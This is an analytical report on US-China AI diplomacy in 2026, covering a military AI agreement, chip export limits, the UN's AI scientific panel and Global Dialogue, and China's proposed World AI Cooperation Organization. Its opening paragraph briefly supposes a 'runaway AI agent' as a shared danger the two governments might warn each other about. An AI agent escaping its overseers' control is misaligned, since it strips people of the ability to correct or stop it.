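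Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he welcomed the limits on remote access to chips. The two policies are compatible because a warning about a runaway AI agent can help both countries and gives away little, while American officials see China's gain from advanced chips as their own loss. Governments can therefore reach more agreements about shared dangers while they fight harder over technology that they think gives a rival an advantage.

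This separation may not last. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, although both countries had an interest in those talks too. It could also suspend the AI dialogue if chip restrictions tighten further. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the latest restrictions would test the improvement in relations. The agreements of 2026 are also very easy to keep, so their survival through two months of disputes over chips is weak evidence that the separation will last.

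### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies, neither of which can bind a government or a company. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise research in an annual report but are not meant to tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the panel's findings and their own policies. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

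The Trump administration opposed both the panel and the idea behind the dialogue. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and most American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Trump repeated his administration's opposition to global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

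China has supported the UN's work and proposed a body of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help developing countries gain access to AI and help governments coordinate their rules and technical standards. President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit in South Korea that November, when it still had no founding treaty or member states. Three days before Li's speech, the White House had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

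If the organisation gains members, that will be poor evidence of convergence, because a country might join for training or cheap computing power. Changes to members' laws would be better evidence.

### Self-interest or a real offer?

Wong and Fedasiuk see Chinese diplomacy on AI as a way to gain commercial and political advantage. They cite initiatives including a governance initiative in 2023, a plan for building other countries' AI capacity in 2024 and a global action plan in 2025. In their view, China gains goodwill among developing countries from these initiatives even if it delivers little. They argue that the United States should take part in these forums and shape the results.

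Chinese officials describe the same activity as an offer open to everyone. Mbachu reported that Xi called for collaboration without rivalries at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. The UN record partly supports this view. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on building capacity. Two years later, the United States voted against a panel with no binding powers, so China could look more cooperative without offering much.

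Both accounts can be true, since a government may want both to gain influence and to prevent accidents. Speeches and votes cannot distinguish the two motives, because they require almost no sacrifice. China would show more convincingly that it wants to prevent accidents if it shared test results for one of its strongest models before release, or accepted a definition of an incident that sometimes obliged it to report embarrassing failures. The same applies to the United States, whose testing centre has published detailed results on Chinese models but has not offered Beijing a similar look at American ones.

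Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published a definition of a reportable incident with the same wording, it would be a bigger step than anything they agreed to in Shenzhen.
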